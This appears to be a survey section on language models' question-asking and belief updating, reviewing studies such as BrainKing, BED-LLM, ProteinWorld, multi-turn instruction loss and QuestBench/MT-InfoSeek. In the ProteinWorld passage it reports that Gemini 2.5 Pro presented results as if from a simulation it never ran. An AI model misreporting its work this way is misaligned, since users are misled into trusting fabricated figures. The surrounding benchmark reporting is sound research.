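*Do Large Language Models have Problem-Solving Capability under Incomplete Information Scenarios?* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainKing, a game in which some answers are deliberately wrong. The asker learns a category at the start, such as "musical instrument", and has 20 questions to find the item, which GPT-4 answers. In the hard mode, two of the answers are wrong and fit a similar item instead, such as a violin when the item is a guitar. The asker's prompt includes a warning that some answers may be wrong, especially the more detailed ones, so the game doesn't test whether a model would suspect wrong answers without being warned.

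| Asker | No planted errors | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.9% | 78.8% | 68.4% | 62.5% |
| Claude 2 | 85.4% | 68.3% | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.8% | 63.7% | 55.2% | 45.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.4% | 55.7% | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 32.2% | 17.4% | 8.0% | 3.3% |

Claude 2 scored slightly higher than GPT-4 when the answers contained no planted errors, but ten points lower when they contained two. A ranking of askers can therefore depend on how reliable the answerer is. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may handle such errors better.

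The paper's turn counts are less trustworthy than its success rates. With four wrong answers, it reports that GPT-4's games averaged 24.5 turns, but the average can't be higher than 23.75. GPT-4 won 62.5% of those games, each within 20 turns, and a game in which the asker never names an item counts as 30 turns.

### Opponents that choose the hardest item

In *Game of Thought*, the answerer always tells the truth but can also make the game difficult, by picking the item that will take the asker longest to find. The game is zero-sum, so each extra question lowers the asker's payoff and raises the answerer's by the same amount.

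The paper's smallest example has three items: Oppenheimer, Alan Turing and *A Beautiful Mind*. The asker can ask whether the item is related to codes, whether it is a movie and whether it is a person. Oppenheimer counts as both a movie and a person, so each question gets a "no" for exactly one item. If the asker always starts with codes, the chooser will avoid Oppenheimer, the only item that question can identify on its own, and the asker will need two questions. An asker who picks the first question at random has a one-in-three chance of finishing after one question, whatever the item, and needs 1.67 on average.

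That random strategy is the asker's half of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a zero-sum game, it keeps the expected number of questions at or below a fixed value whichever item the chooser picks, and no other strategy can guarantee a lower value. The expected number is an average over the asker's random choices, so a single game can still take more questions.

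The same reasoning applies when some items matter more than others, such as a dangerous disease in a diagnosis. Suppose each question adds a penalty of 3 when the item is Oppenheimer and 2 otherwise. The asker should then ask about codes first three-quarters of the time, and start with each of the other questions one-eighth of the time. This makes the expected penalty 3.75 for every item. If the asker were equally likely to start with any of the questions, the expected penalty for Oppenheimer would be 5.

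For larger sets, the method builds the same kind of question tree as *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, the search method from the previous section. It then solves the tree as a game and draws the next question at random with the probabilities that the solution gives. These are the results for the hardest item in each set, with GPT-4.1:

| Set | Game solving | Tree search | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
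| 136 common items | 10.2 | 11 | 13.8 |
| 128 mixed items | 11.8 | 13 | 16.2 |
| 25 cat and dog breeds | 7.4 | 9 | 7.8 |
| 100 diseases | 12.2 | 13 | 16.8 |
| 59 car faults | 7.9 | 9 | 12.7 |

The game-solving figures are averages over ten plays of the hardest item, so individual games may have taken longer than the table suggests. The advantage over the tree search is about one question. The advantage is larger with importance weights, and the worst cost for the diseases falls from 110 to 78.

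Average results hide this difference. In the disease set, with Qwen 2.5 72B as the model, the two methods needed similar numbers of questions on average when diseases occurred at roughly the dataset's frequencies. When the researchers made the tree search's worst disease very common, it needed far more questions on average than game solving. Making game solving's worst disease common produced no comparable gap. The difference disappears if every group of candidates can be split exactly in half, so game solving helps when the available questions split the candidates unevenly.

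All of this assumes that the answerer makes no mistakes. A strategy that works even for the hardest item can still fail if the answerer wrongly says "no".

### Keeping a secret item

In the tests so far, the answerer's prompt contains the item. But when a user asks a chatbot to think of something, the model may have no record of its choice on the next turn, because standard chat interfaces discard its private reasoning between turns and keep only the visible conversation. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from November 2025, in which Gemini 3's reasoning summary named GALAXY as the secret word. One turn later the player asked for an A, and Gemini 3 said there was none, this time reasoning from the word JUNGLE.

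They also prove that this is a limit of the setup. If the conversation so far fits two different secrets, some question has a different correct answer for each. A model that sees only the conversation has the same probabilities of answering that question yes or no in both cases, so it can't be reliably right in both. The argument holds only if the secret varies between games, since a host that always picked "planet" could stay consistent without any memory.

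Like Siegler in his experiments, a model can avoid contradicting itself without having a secret. Passing a test for contradictions therefore doesn't show that the model made a fixed choice.

*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model contradicts itself when answering questions. The model picks a noun from a list of 80 to 100 and answers up to 20 questions about the noun and its categories, while a program checks the answers against each other. Gemini 2.0 Pro avoided contradictions in 95.5% of its games, and the cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did so in 82.5%.

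Longer games are much harder. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a Yes-No Game in which a model answers up to 250 questions comparing its secret object with others, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o finished 13.5% of 200 games without contradicting itself. The paper attributes the failures mainly to the model not holding a secret object in mind. But when the researchers told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it still finished only 27.5% of games without a contradiction, so most of its failures must have had another cause.

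The same paper tests whether a model settles on a fixed choice. The researchers asked each model to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on in separate conversations, repeating each question 200 times. If a model picks one number and answers honestly, the ten probabilities of a yes add up to 1. For seven of the 17 models they added up to 0, because the answer was always no. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1, at 1.09, but its total was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20, so the near match was probably a coincidence.

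Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, let a model choose one of ten items and, after every turn, asked it in a separate copy of the conversation which one it had chosen. The reported item changed at least once in nearly every game, often without any visible contradiction. The paper describes this as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the side question adds new text, so the reply can't show what the model had chosen before. If many copies of a game run without randomness until the final question, they are all in the same state when it is asked. If they then give different answers, none of them had settled on its answer earlier. On this view, the model may never have chosen an item, so the changes in its reports may not show a drifting belief.

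Baldelli and colleagues test whether a model sticks to one secret by copying a game after four turns. One copy has to reveal the secret, and the others have to confirm or deny five candidates that all fit the conversation. To pass, the model must confirm the secret it revealed and deny the rest. Open models of the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families passed between 2% and 26% of 50 runs per condition. When the harness kept a short private note that the model rewrote every turn, Qwen3 235B passed every run of Hangman, but Qwen3 32B, also with a note, passed only 18% of runs when it played a patient with a hidden illness. Experimenters can easily avoid the problem by storing the secret outside the conversation and showing it to the answerer every time.

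### Checking an answerer

The most direct way to check an answerer is to compare its answers with human labels, as Bertolazzi and colleagues did for ChatGPT. But labeling is slow, and people disagree about some questions. Grand and colleagues excluded the disputed questions, so their accuracy figures are probably too high for both people and models.

Repeating a question many times tests only how stable the answers are, so a model that always says a whale is not a mammal will pass. Rule-based programs, like the one in *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, similarly catch contradictions but miss consistent errors.

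A second model can read whole transcripts cheaply, and Luo and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 this way to look for contradictions. In BrainKing, GPT-4 was the answerer, one of the askers and the judge of whether askers recovered from false leads, so any mistake it tends to make could affect all three roles. The judge's scores are also hard to interpret, because the paper defines a score of 1 as never recovering but treats high scores as good.

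Once researchers know an answerer's error rate, they can account for it in the test. In CaptainQA, which tests the question-asking side of Battleship, Grand and colleagues gave every Captain the same Spotter, GPT-5 with reasoning and programs. This Spotter had answered 6% of the SpotterQA questions incorrectly, so they set ε, the assumed error rate, to a more cautious 10%.

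## Keeping track of what the answers imply

Reliable answers help only if the asker works out what they imply, which is easy to get wrong even in a small problem. Suppose there are four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time and green 10% of the time, and the other three show each color half the time. A player who doesn't know which button is the 90% one presses A four times and sees three reds and a green, then presses B once and sees red. B is more likely than A to be the 90% button, even though A has produced more reds.

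The buttons come from a game used to compare people with models in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026). The answer follows from Bayes' rule, the updating formula from the first section. All four buttons start with equal weight because each is equally likely to be the biased one. The biased button is 1.8 times as likely as an ordinary one to show red (0.9 ÷ 0.5), so each red multiplies the pressed button's weight by 1.8. It is a fifth as likely to show green (0.1 ÷ 0.5), so each green multiplies the weight by 0.2. Dividing each weight by the total gives the new probabilities.

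| Button | Seen so far | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | three reds, one green | 1.8³ × 0.2 = 1.17 | 23% |
| B | one red | 1.8 | 36% |
| C | nothing | 1 | 20% |
| D | nothing | 1 | 20% |

It takes three reds to offset one green, and a player who only counts reds will miss this. The order of the presses doesn't matter.

Bayes' rule is the usual standard for updating because it follows from general principles of rational choice. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) appeal to Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms. In a related argument about betting, someone who gives one outcome a probability of 60% and the only alternative 50%, and treats these as fair prices, will pay 1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays out 1. Philosophers call this guaranteed loss of 0.10 a Dutch book.

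Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in models' forecasts. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election and a non-Democrat 55%. Across three models and three kinds of test, most rates of inconsistency were above 50% when each question had its own conversation. When related questions shared a conversation, Gemini was inconsistent in three of 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model from 2026, in one. The rates for separate conversations probably overstate the problem, because the researchers counted any difference, however small, and sampled with some randomness, so even the same question asked twice could have counted as inconsistent. Still, a model's beliefs seem to depend a good deal on what is in the current conversation.

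### Trusting the conversation

The simplest way to update a model's belief is to leave the earlier questions and answers in the prompt, which researchers call in-context updating. This doesn't guarantee that the updated belief follows Bayes' rule, or even that it agrees with the answers.

In an example from Choudhury and colleagues, the asker has learned that the hidden person is male and often associated with civil rights or social justice. Asked for people who fit, GPT-4o-mini lists fifteen, including Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. In another test, the researchers independently sampled 200 guesses after two answers, and most of the guesses named one of a few famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh. So a belief built this way can include candidates that the answers have ruled out and omit most of those that still fit.

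They suggest two reasons. First, the answers in a good game are deliberately different from one another, which may make them harder to combine. Second, examples in a prompt may help mostly by showing a model which familiar task it faces, but the model can learn what a hidden item is only from the answers.

### BED-LLM step by step

BED-LLM keeps the model but takes the bookkeeping away from it. The name stands for Bayesian experimental design with large language models. Before each question in Twenty Questions, a program goes through these steps:

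1. **Sample hypotheses.** The model writes a varied list of items that might be the answer. The program aims for at least 15 and repeats the request if too few survive the next step.
2. **Discard contradictions.** For each item and each earlier question, the model estimates how likely the recorded answer would be if that item were the hidden one. An item goes if any of these probabilities falls below 0.2. The remaining items all get the same probability, and those that still fit stay on the list for the next turn.
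3. **Propose questions.** The model sees the list and suggests about 15 questions that would divide it.
4. **Estimate the expected information gain (EIG).** For every question and item, the model gives the probability of each answer, and the program calculates the EIG from these.
5. **Ask.** The program puts the question with the highest EIG to the answerer. If only one item is left, it asks about that item directly.
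6. **Update.** The new question and answer join the history, and the process starts again.

Unlike the tree search in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, BED-LLM allows an answer to be uncertain even when the item is known. If *pₙ* is the probability of a yes when item *n* is the hidden one, *p̄* is the average of these over the N items, and H(x) is again the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability x, then

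EIG ≈ H(p̄) − (1/N) · Σ H(pₙ)

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second measures how unpredictable it would be, on average, if the asker already knew the item. Only the difference between them measures how much the answer would reveal about which item it is.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers for a game in which the hidden person is a man born in the 20th century. The remaining candidates include Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley.

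| Question | Uncertainty now | Uncertainty if the person were known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Is this person an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The last question, whether the hidden person prefers thrash metal, would barely change the odds between Obama and Elvis, because the answer is equally hard to predict for both. But a method that looks only for unpredictable answers would rate it almost as highly as the first question and could waste a turn on it.

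### What checking the hypotheses is worth

The main tests used 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. The asker knew only the category. After every turn, the program made a best guess from the current belief, which did not use up a question. The success rate is the share of games in which the final guess was right. The table below shows the results for GPT-4o. The last four rows are versions of BED-LLM, each with one part changed.

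| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Written reasoning before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Most even split of the checked list | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Hypotheses not checked against the history | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Model picks the question, no EIG calculation | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Second term of the EIG left out | 88% | 64% | 49% |
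| Uncertainty measured over items, not answers | 70% | 55% | 26% |

With 100 games per figure, gaps of a few points could be chance, but most are much larger. Across six models and three sets of items, BED-LLM beat plain prompting by an average of 40 percentage points in the paper's results table (37.4 in its text), and it beat the even-split method by 15.

Without the check in step 2, GPT-4o's success on animals falls from 93% to 25%, well below plain prompting. All six models lost between 38 and 70 points on this task. The same model still proposes the questions, and the EIG formula is unchanged, but the program now applies it to a list that includes items the answers have ruled out. It may therefore choose a question that separates a possible item from one already ruled out.

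The check also uses the same model. GPT-4o-mini lists Rosa Parks as a man who fits the answers, then rejects her when the program asks it to check her against that one answer. The model had the relevant fact but made the error when it had to apply every answer at once while writing a list. This agrees with what Bertolazzi and colleagues found when they tested ChatGPT on properties it had supplied itself.

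The ablation doesn't separate bad questions from bad final guesses, since both depend on the unchecked list. Unchecked lists also didn't always do worse than plain prompting. GPT-4o did slightly better with them on celebrities, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 25% with them on animals, compared with 8% with plain prompting.

The last row of the table shows another inconsistency. EIG can be calculated from how uncertain the answer would be for each item, or from how uncertain the item would be after each possible answer. The two calculations must give the same number if a model's probabilities are consistent, but with GPT-4o they produced success rates of 93% and 70%, respectively. Choudhury and colleagues argue that a model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" are more trustworthy than its probabilities for thousands of possible animals.

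In most of these games, the answerer was a copy of the asker's model, but BED-LLM kept its advantage when a different model answered. However, it took about two and a half hours to play the hundred animal games with Qwen 2.5 72B, compared with 26 minutes for plain prompting. Its gains were also smaller in learning a person's taste in films from five multiple-choice questions.

All six models date from 2024, and none was trained to write out long reasoning. In October 2026, Filbry and colleagues rebuilt BED-LLM and ran it on 40 animals with three open reasoning models from that year, two from the Gemma 4 family and Qwen 3.6 35B. BED-LLM no longer had a consistent advantage over the same models playing from the conversation alone. These models could do the bookkeeping in their own reasoning, and their prompt told them to list up to ten animals that still fit, propose up to ten questions, estimate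 the EIG of each and ask the best one.

### Comparing beliefs with the exact answer

Winning more games is indirect evidence of better updating. Filbry and colleagues also compared models' stated probabilities with the correct ones, in a task called ProteinWorld. A program invents proteins, gives each a range of likely values for several invented properties, and lists these ranges in the prompt. The model receives the results of experiments on an unknown protein and states, for each invented protein, the probability that it is the unknown one. Because the proteins and their properties are invented, the model cannot rely on memorized facts.

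In one small example, four proteins are equally likely at first, and the experiment measures a value of −1.47. The probability density of this result is 0.354 for the protein Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and practically zero for the other two. Bayes' rule therefore gives Xylocorein a probability of 0.354 ÷ (0.354 + 0.012), or 96.7%, and Nebulase 3.3%. With its reasoning switched off, Gemma 4 31B answered 64.3% and 35.7%. It ranked the proteins correctly but treated evidence of about 29 to 1 as less than 2 to 1. With reasoning on, it gave the exact probabilities.

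Across 40 longer runs, all five models without reasoning ended up assigning the true protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a program that followed Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments. With reasoning on, the three models that support it came very close to the correct probabilities however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the program did. The remaining errors came from arithmetic mistakes or from running out of space. The models also often spent thousands of words rechecking a correct result.

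In Twenty Questions, a model's judgements can't be checked against an exact answer, because nobody can list every animal and its probability. The researchers instead tested whether the judgements were consistent with each other. They asked the model how likely each separate answer would be for an animal, multiplied these probabilities, and compared the result with the model's judgement of whether the animal fitted all the answers together. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

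Reasoning alone did not give accurate probabilities when there was no simple formula for them. In a harder version of ProteinWorld, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly concluded that the task required simulating thousands of random cases. It could not run a simulation, but it reported results as if it had run one, and gave 85% to a protein whose true probability was 26%. When the prompt told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations and gave zero to two proteins with true probabilities of 16% and 26%. Like a deleted candidate, a protein given zero stays ruled out whatever later evidence shows. Once the model could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation, and all four of its probabilities were within two percentage points of the true ones.

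Models that don't reason at length go wrong in different directions depending on their size. In *BayesBench* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues showed seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, a series of coin flips and asked for the next one. If every bias of the coin is equally likely at first, the correct probability of heads is

(1 + heads so far) ÷ (2 + flips so far)

After eight heads in ten flips, for example, this gives 9/12, or 75%. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too close to 0% or 100%. Some of this overconfidence may come from the wording of the prompt, which told the model to "Predict the next flip". The researchers measured the model's belief by the probability it gave to the word for heads. If a coin favours heads, the best single prediction is always heads, so a model that maximises its accuracy should give that answer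 every time.

A second task is harder to explain this way. The models saw one user's film ratings, worked out which of four viewer types the user was, and predicted the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predictions did not reliably improve to match.

Models' beliefs can also drift as an interaction gets longer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a study of games with hidden information, found that models' updates were roughly Bayesian at first and became less so over time.

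### Gathering evidence and using it

Guiomar and colleagues designed the button game to distinguish between players who lose because they press uninformative buttons and those who lose because they misread the results. Each game allows between 2 and 15 presses, after which the player names the biased button. The presses themselves earn nothing. Up to three buttons may be unavailable in each round, so a player can't always keep pressing the same one.

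The best possible strategy turns out to be simple: always press the available button that is currently most likely to be the biased one, and name the most likely one at the end. It wins 67.8% of games, since the shortest ones are largely luck. The researchers then split each player's shortfall in two:

- Sampling loss is the gap between the best strategy and what perfect reasoning would have achieved with the player's own presses.
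- Inference loss is the gap between that perfect reasoning and the player's actual success.

Forty-six people played 100 games each and won about 61% of them. The reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well when set to high effort, but they lost points in a different part of the game.

| | Sampling loss (points) | Inference loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
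| Eight reasoning models, high effort | 5.1 | 2.9 |

People chose their presses (sampling) almost perfectly and made more mistakes in working out what the results implied (inference), whereas the models made more mistakes in choosing presses. Moving the same eight models from low to high effort cut their inference loss by 10.9 points on average and their sampling loss by only 3.0. In 15-press games at low effort, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen, and the button it named had a 52% probability of being right, given the evidence. At high effort, this probability rose to 80%.

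The amount of reasoning doesn't explain the difference. The open model gpt-oss-20b wrote more before its presses than before its final answers, yet its presses improved less. Similarly, in the city game of Pedrozo and colleagues, reasoning helped Qwen3-8B more with naming the city than with collecting information.

Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of memory to each player's choices. Some weak players were "stubborn", giving too much weight to early evidence, and others were "forgetful", giving too much to recent evidence. Good players weighted both about equally, as Bayes' rule requires. In one game, the evidence began to favor button A over button C around the eleventh press. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b switched to A and its internal activity shifted to A too, while at low effort both stayed with C.

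The comparison with people has some limits. The screen stopped people from choosing unavailable buttons, but the models could choose them and waste a turn. When the researchers excluded games where this happened, reasoning still helped inference more. They also tested only one set of odds, and a less strongly biased button might change both the best strategy and the gap.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

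In ProteinWorld, the model receives all the evidence in one prompt at every step. In an ordinary conversation, the evidence arrives between the model's own replies, and those replies become part of what it reads next. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how much this matters. They took 600 complete instructions and cut each into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. One was a school maths problem:

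1. How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?
2. He's preparing for it with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs per hour.
4. He needs 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth piece, three hours looks like the answer. The fifth piece means that Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour, so Jay needs five hours. A model that has already answered "three hours" has to detect that its answer is no longer correct.

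Fifteen models worked on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Their scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces over several messages than when it came all at once, even though the models could try again after each new piece and a correct attempt ended the conversation as a success. When all the pieces came as a list in one message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so splitting up the instruction explains little of the drop.

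Most of the fall came from inconsistency. The researchers ran every conversation ten times. Scores near the top of each model's range fell by 16%, while the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled. Minimizing the randomness in the models' replies did not close this gap. Reasoning did not help either, as OpenAI's o3 lost 36% and DeepSeek-R1 lost 39%. Reasoning models' longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which the models could later mistake for the user's requirements.

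Laban and colleagues point to models answering too early and then building on their mistakes in later answers. Models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns, so they overlooked information in the middle. A test that added reminders to four of the tasks helps separate these causes.

| How the instruction arrives | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
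| As a list of pieces, in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

In the last row, the final message contains everything the model needs, just as the list does, but GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than with the list alone. Forgetting the middle pieces therefore can't be the whole explanation, and something earlier in the conversation was also lowering the score.

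In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. On a scale of 0 to 100, piecemeal instructions lowered the scores of GPT-5.6 Luna by 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 by 16.4, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o. The problem was therefore smaller in 2026 but still there, at least with replies limited to 1,000 tokens, which may have left little room for reasoning. To test whether the model's own replies were the cause, they then replayed the conversations with every reply before the last one replaced by "Acknowledged".

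This raised scores by only 2.7 points on average, but the effect varied widely by type of task. Tasks that required calls to outside software gained 22 points, while coding tasks lost 13, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program contain useful work. Among tasks graded only as right or wrong, the change fixed 51% of the failures but caused 15% of the earlier successes to fail.

Researchers selected 237 conversations that had gone badly and tried replacing one reply at a time. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure probably overstates how many conversations contained a harmful reply, because each conversation got about six attempts and results sometimes changed when the researchers reran the same thing. In a smaller test with Qwen3-14B that allowed for this, replacing a single reply still improved results by 8 points on average.

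*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar fall on questions that require several facts, even when the model could retrieve documents. Training may help more than retrieval. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B learned to wait for the complete instruction before answering, and its accuracy on piecemeal instructions rose from 45% to 72%.

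## Recognising missing information and knowing when to stop

In Laban and colleagues' simulated conversations, the user eventually supplied every missing piece of information, whether or not the model asked for it. Real users often leave something out without noticing. The model then has to recognise that it can't answer yet, work out what it needs, ask for it, and stop asking once it has enough.

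### What counts as missing

Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have left? *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) uses this example to define an underspecified task. A task has variables (the eggs at the start, the eggs eaten and the eggs left), constraints that link them (left = start − eaten), some known values (eaten = 1) and a target, which is the variable the user wants to know. The task is underspecified if the constraints and known values leave more than one possible value for the target. Janet's question isn't ambiguous, since it has only one meaning, but nobody can answer it without knowing how many eggs she started with.

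A set of unknown variables is sufficient if knowing their values would determine the target, whatever those values are. The number of missing values, *k*, is the size of the smallest sufficient set. For Janet's eggs, *k* is 1.

Huang and colleagues illustrate larger values of *k* in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, the 2026 study whose Twenty Questions results came up earlier. An animal can swim, and it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The asker can find out three things about it:

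1. Does it have gills? If so, it is the shark.
2. Does it lay eggs? If not, it is the dolphin.
3. Does it have feathers? If so, it is the penguin, and otherwise it is the turtle.

In this order, identifying the shark takes one question and the penguin three. All three traits are needed to tell the four animals apart, so *k* is 3.

*k* describes the worst case, so a particular game can be shorter. According to the paper, identifying the penguin takes all three answers, but the penguin is the only animal on the list with feathers, so an asker who started with feathers would need only one. The turtle is a better example of a hard case because some sharks lay eggs, which means that any two of the turtle's answers also fit another animal. *k* also depends on which questions the rules allow. Two questions, "Is it warm-blooded?" and "Does it lay eggs on land?", would separate the four animals.

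### One missing fact

QuestBench covers the case *k* = 1. The model sees a problem and a list of possible questions, and has to pick one whose answer would determine the target. A program can work out which questions do this, so nobody has to judge whether a question is good.

In the logic problems, the model is given rules about an imaginary person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and must work out whether Alice has some other property. In the planning problems, the model sees part of an arrangement of blocks and must ask about whatever determines the shortest way to rearrange them. Some planning problems need no question, and the model can say so. The maths problems are school exercises, written either in words or as equations, from which annotators removed one necessary number.

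| | Logic | Planning | Maths, equations | Maths, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |
| Search program, ten steps deep | 99.8% | 93.9% | 100% | 100% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. They did well on the maths problems, where there are few variables to choose from. On logic and planning, the best of them picked a correct question less than half the time, while a simple search program found nearly all the correct questions.

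To check whether the models couldn't solve such problems, Li, Kim and Wang put the missing fact back and kept only the problems that a model could then solve. Accuracy at choosing questions rose on planning, by 6.5 points for Gemini, but hardly changed on logic. The logic result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the answers are only true or false and a model passed if it solved any one of several restored versions, so a model that guessed would usually have passed. Huang and colleagues later found a clearer case in Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from 2026. It solved every logic problem with one missing value once it had that value, but identified the missing variable in only 47% of them.

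QuestBench also tests whether models notice that information is missing, by mixing complete and incomplete problems and letting the model reply "not sure". About 42% of the planning problems were incomplete. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o answered "not sure" on about 0.7% of all the planning problems, Gemini on about 1.4% and Claude on about 4.6%. Noticing a gap and locating it were largely separate skills, with rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.29.

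### Right answers without the information

Most tests of this kind score a model by its share of correct final answers, which is a poor measure of how well it asks questions if it can guess well. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), for example, turns multiple-choice medical exam questions into conversations. The model starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint. It may then question a simulated patient, whose replies come from the full record, before it picks an answer.

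GPT-3.5 chose the right answer in 55.8% of cases with the full record, 45.6% with only the starting information and 36.7% with no information about the patient. When it could also ask questions after seeing the starting information, its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 42.2%. Across models, the option to ask reduced accuracy by an average of 11.3% in relative terms.

Most of the time, the models didn't ask anything. When they did, they often repeated themselves or asked about things that weren't in the record, which seems to have confused them. Removing GPT-3.5's repeated questions and rewriting the rest of the conversation as a paragraph raised its accuracy by 5.7 points, to above its score with no questions. GPT-3.5 had therefore obtained useful information from the patient, but used it badly when it was presented as a dialogue.

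A separate check on confidence helped more. Before each turn, the model wrote out its reasons and rated its confidence on a five-point scale. It did this three times and could answer only if the average rating was high enough. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by 22.3% in relative terms over the plain version, which closed about half of the gap between its accuracy with only the starting information and its accuracy with the full record. Requiring a set number of questions worked less well, because accuracy fell once that number became too high.

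Huang and colleagues used the same cases to measure how often a model can guess the right answer. They gave Qwen3-30B, a reasoning model, only the starting information and told it to answer at once. It was right in 58% to 69% of cases, depending on the set of exam questions, compared with 86% to 91% with the full record. A model of this size that scores 65% in MediQ may therefore have learned nothing from its questions. *ALFA* (2025) reduces this problem by changing only the model that writes the questions. One fixed model decides when to stop and what to answer, so any difference in accuracy should come from the questions.

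### Several missing facts

Huang and colleagues took a more direct approach in MT-InfoSeek, the test suite they published in August 2026. It extends QuestBench to tasks that lack up to four values, and contains 5,251 problems in five domains:

- logic, with the same kind of rules about Alice
- school maths, written as equations
- gene regulation, where genes switch each other on and off by known rules and the model must predict the state in which the network settles
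- medicine, based on 59 decision trees from clinical guidelines and textbooks
- Twenty Questions.

More than half of the problems are school maths, which most of the models did well on. The informative results come from the other domains and a harder set of 524 artificial maths problems.

In the first of three tests, the model has to say how many values are missing, and in the second, which ones. The third is a full interaction, in which the model asks for one value per turn and decides each time whether to ask again or answer. It normally lasts at most ten turns, or twenty in Twenty Questions. In the logic, gene and maths problems, a program supplies the values, so the answers to the model's questions are never wrong.

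The full interaction in these three domains gets two scores. Accuracy is whether the final answer is right. Final sufficiency is whether the values the model collected leave only one possible answer. The scores can differ because a model can collect everything and still reason badly, or collect too little and guess right. Most problems outside maths come in several versions that start with the same information but have different hidden answers, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most likely answer.

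The researchers ran the first two tests on 600 logic problems, all of them incomplete. Models called only 0.6% of the problems complete. This is limited evidence that they can recognise missing information, because a model that always reported a gap would have scored perfectly.

They were much worse at saying how many values were missing. GPT-5 gave the right number for 93.5% of problems with one missing value, 50% of those with two and 25.5% of those with three. Most errors were underestimates. On problems with two missing values, where two of the wrong options were too low (0 and 1) and two were too high (3 and 4), models on average underestimated more than four times as often as they overestimated.

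Naming the missing variables was harder still. No model picked exactly the right set for more than 40% of problems with two missing values, or for more than 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many to pick helped only a little.

### Stopping too early and too late

When GPT-5 could ask for one value at a time, it collected enough information in 95.5% of games with three values missing. But in these two tests, also with three values missing, it identified how many were missing only about a quarter of the time and the exact set 17.5% of the time. It didn't need a complete plan in advance in the full interaction, probably because each answer made it easier to see what to ask next. For the same total number of questions, models generally collected more of what they needed by spreading the questions over several turns than by asking them all at once.

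The table shows the logic games with three missing values. The last column gives the share of all games in which the model kept asking questions after it had enough information.

| Model | Enough information | Right answer | Average questions | Asked more than needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 97.3% | 4.7 | 81.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 90.3% | 95.3% | 5.1 | 81.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 93.5% | 5.5 | 79.0% |
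| Qwen3.5-122B | 75.8% | 87.5% | 4.7 | 66.8% |
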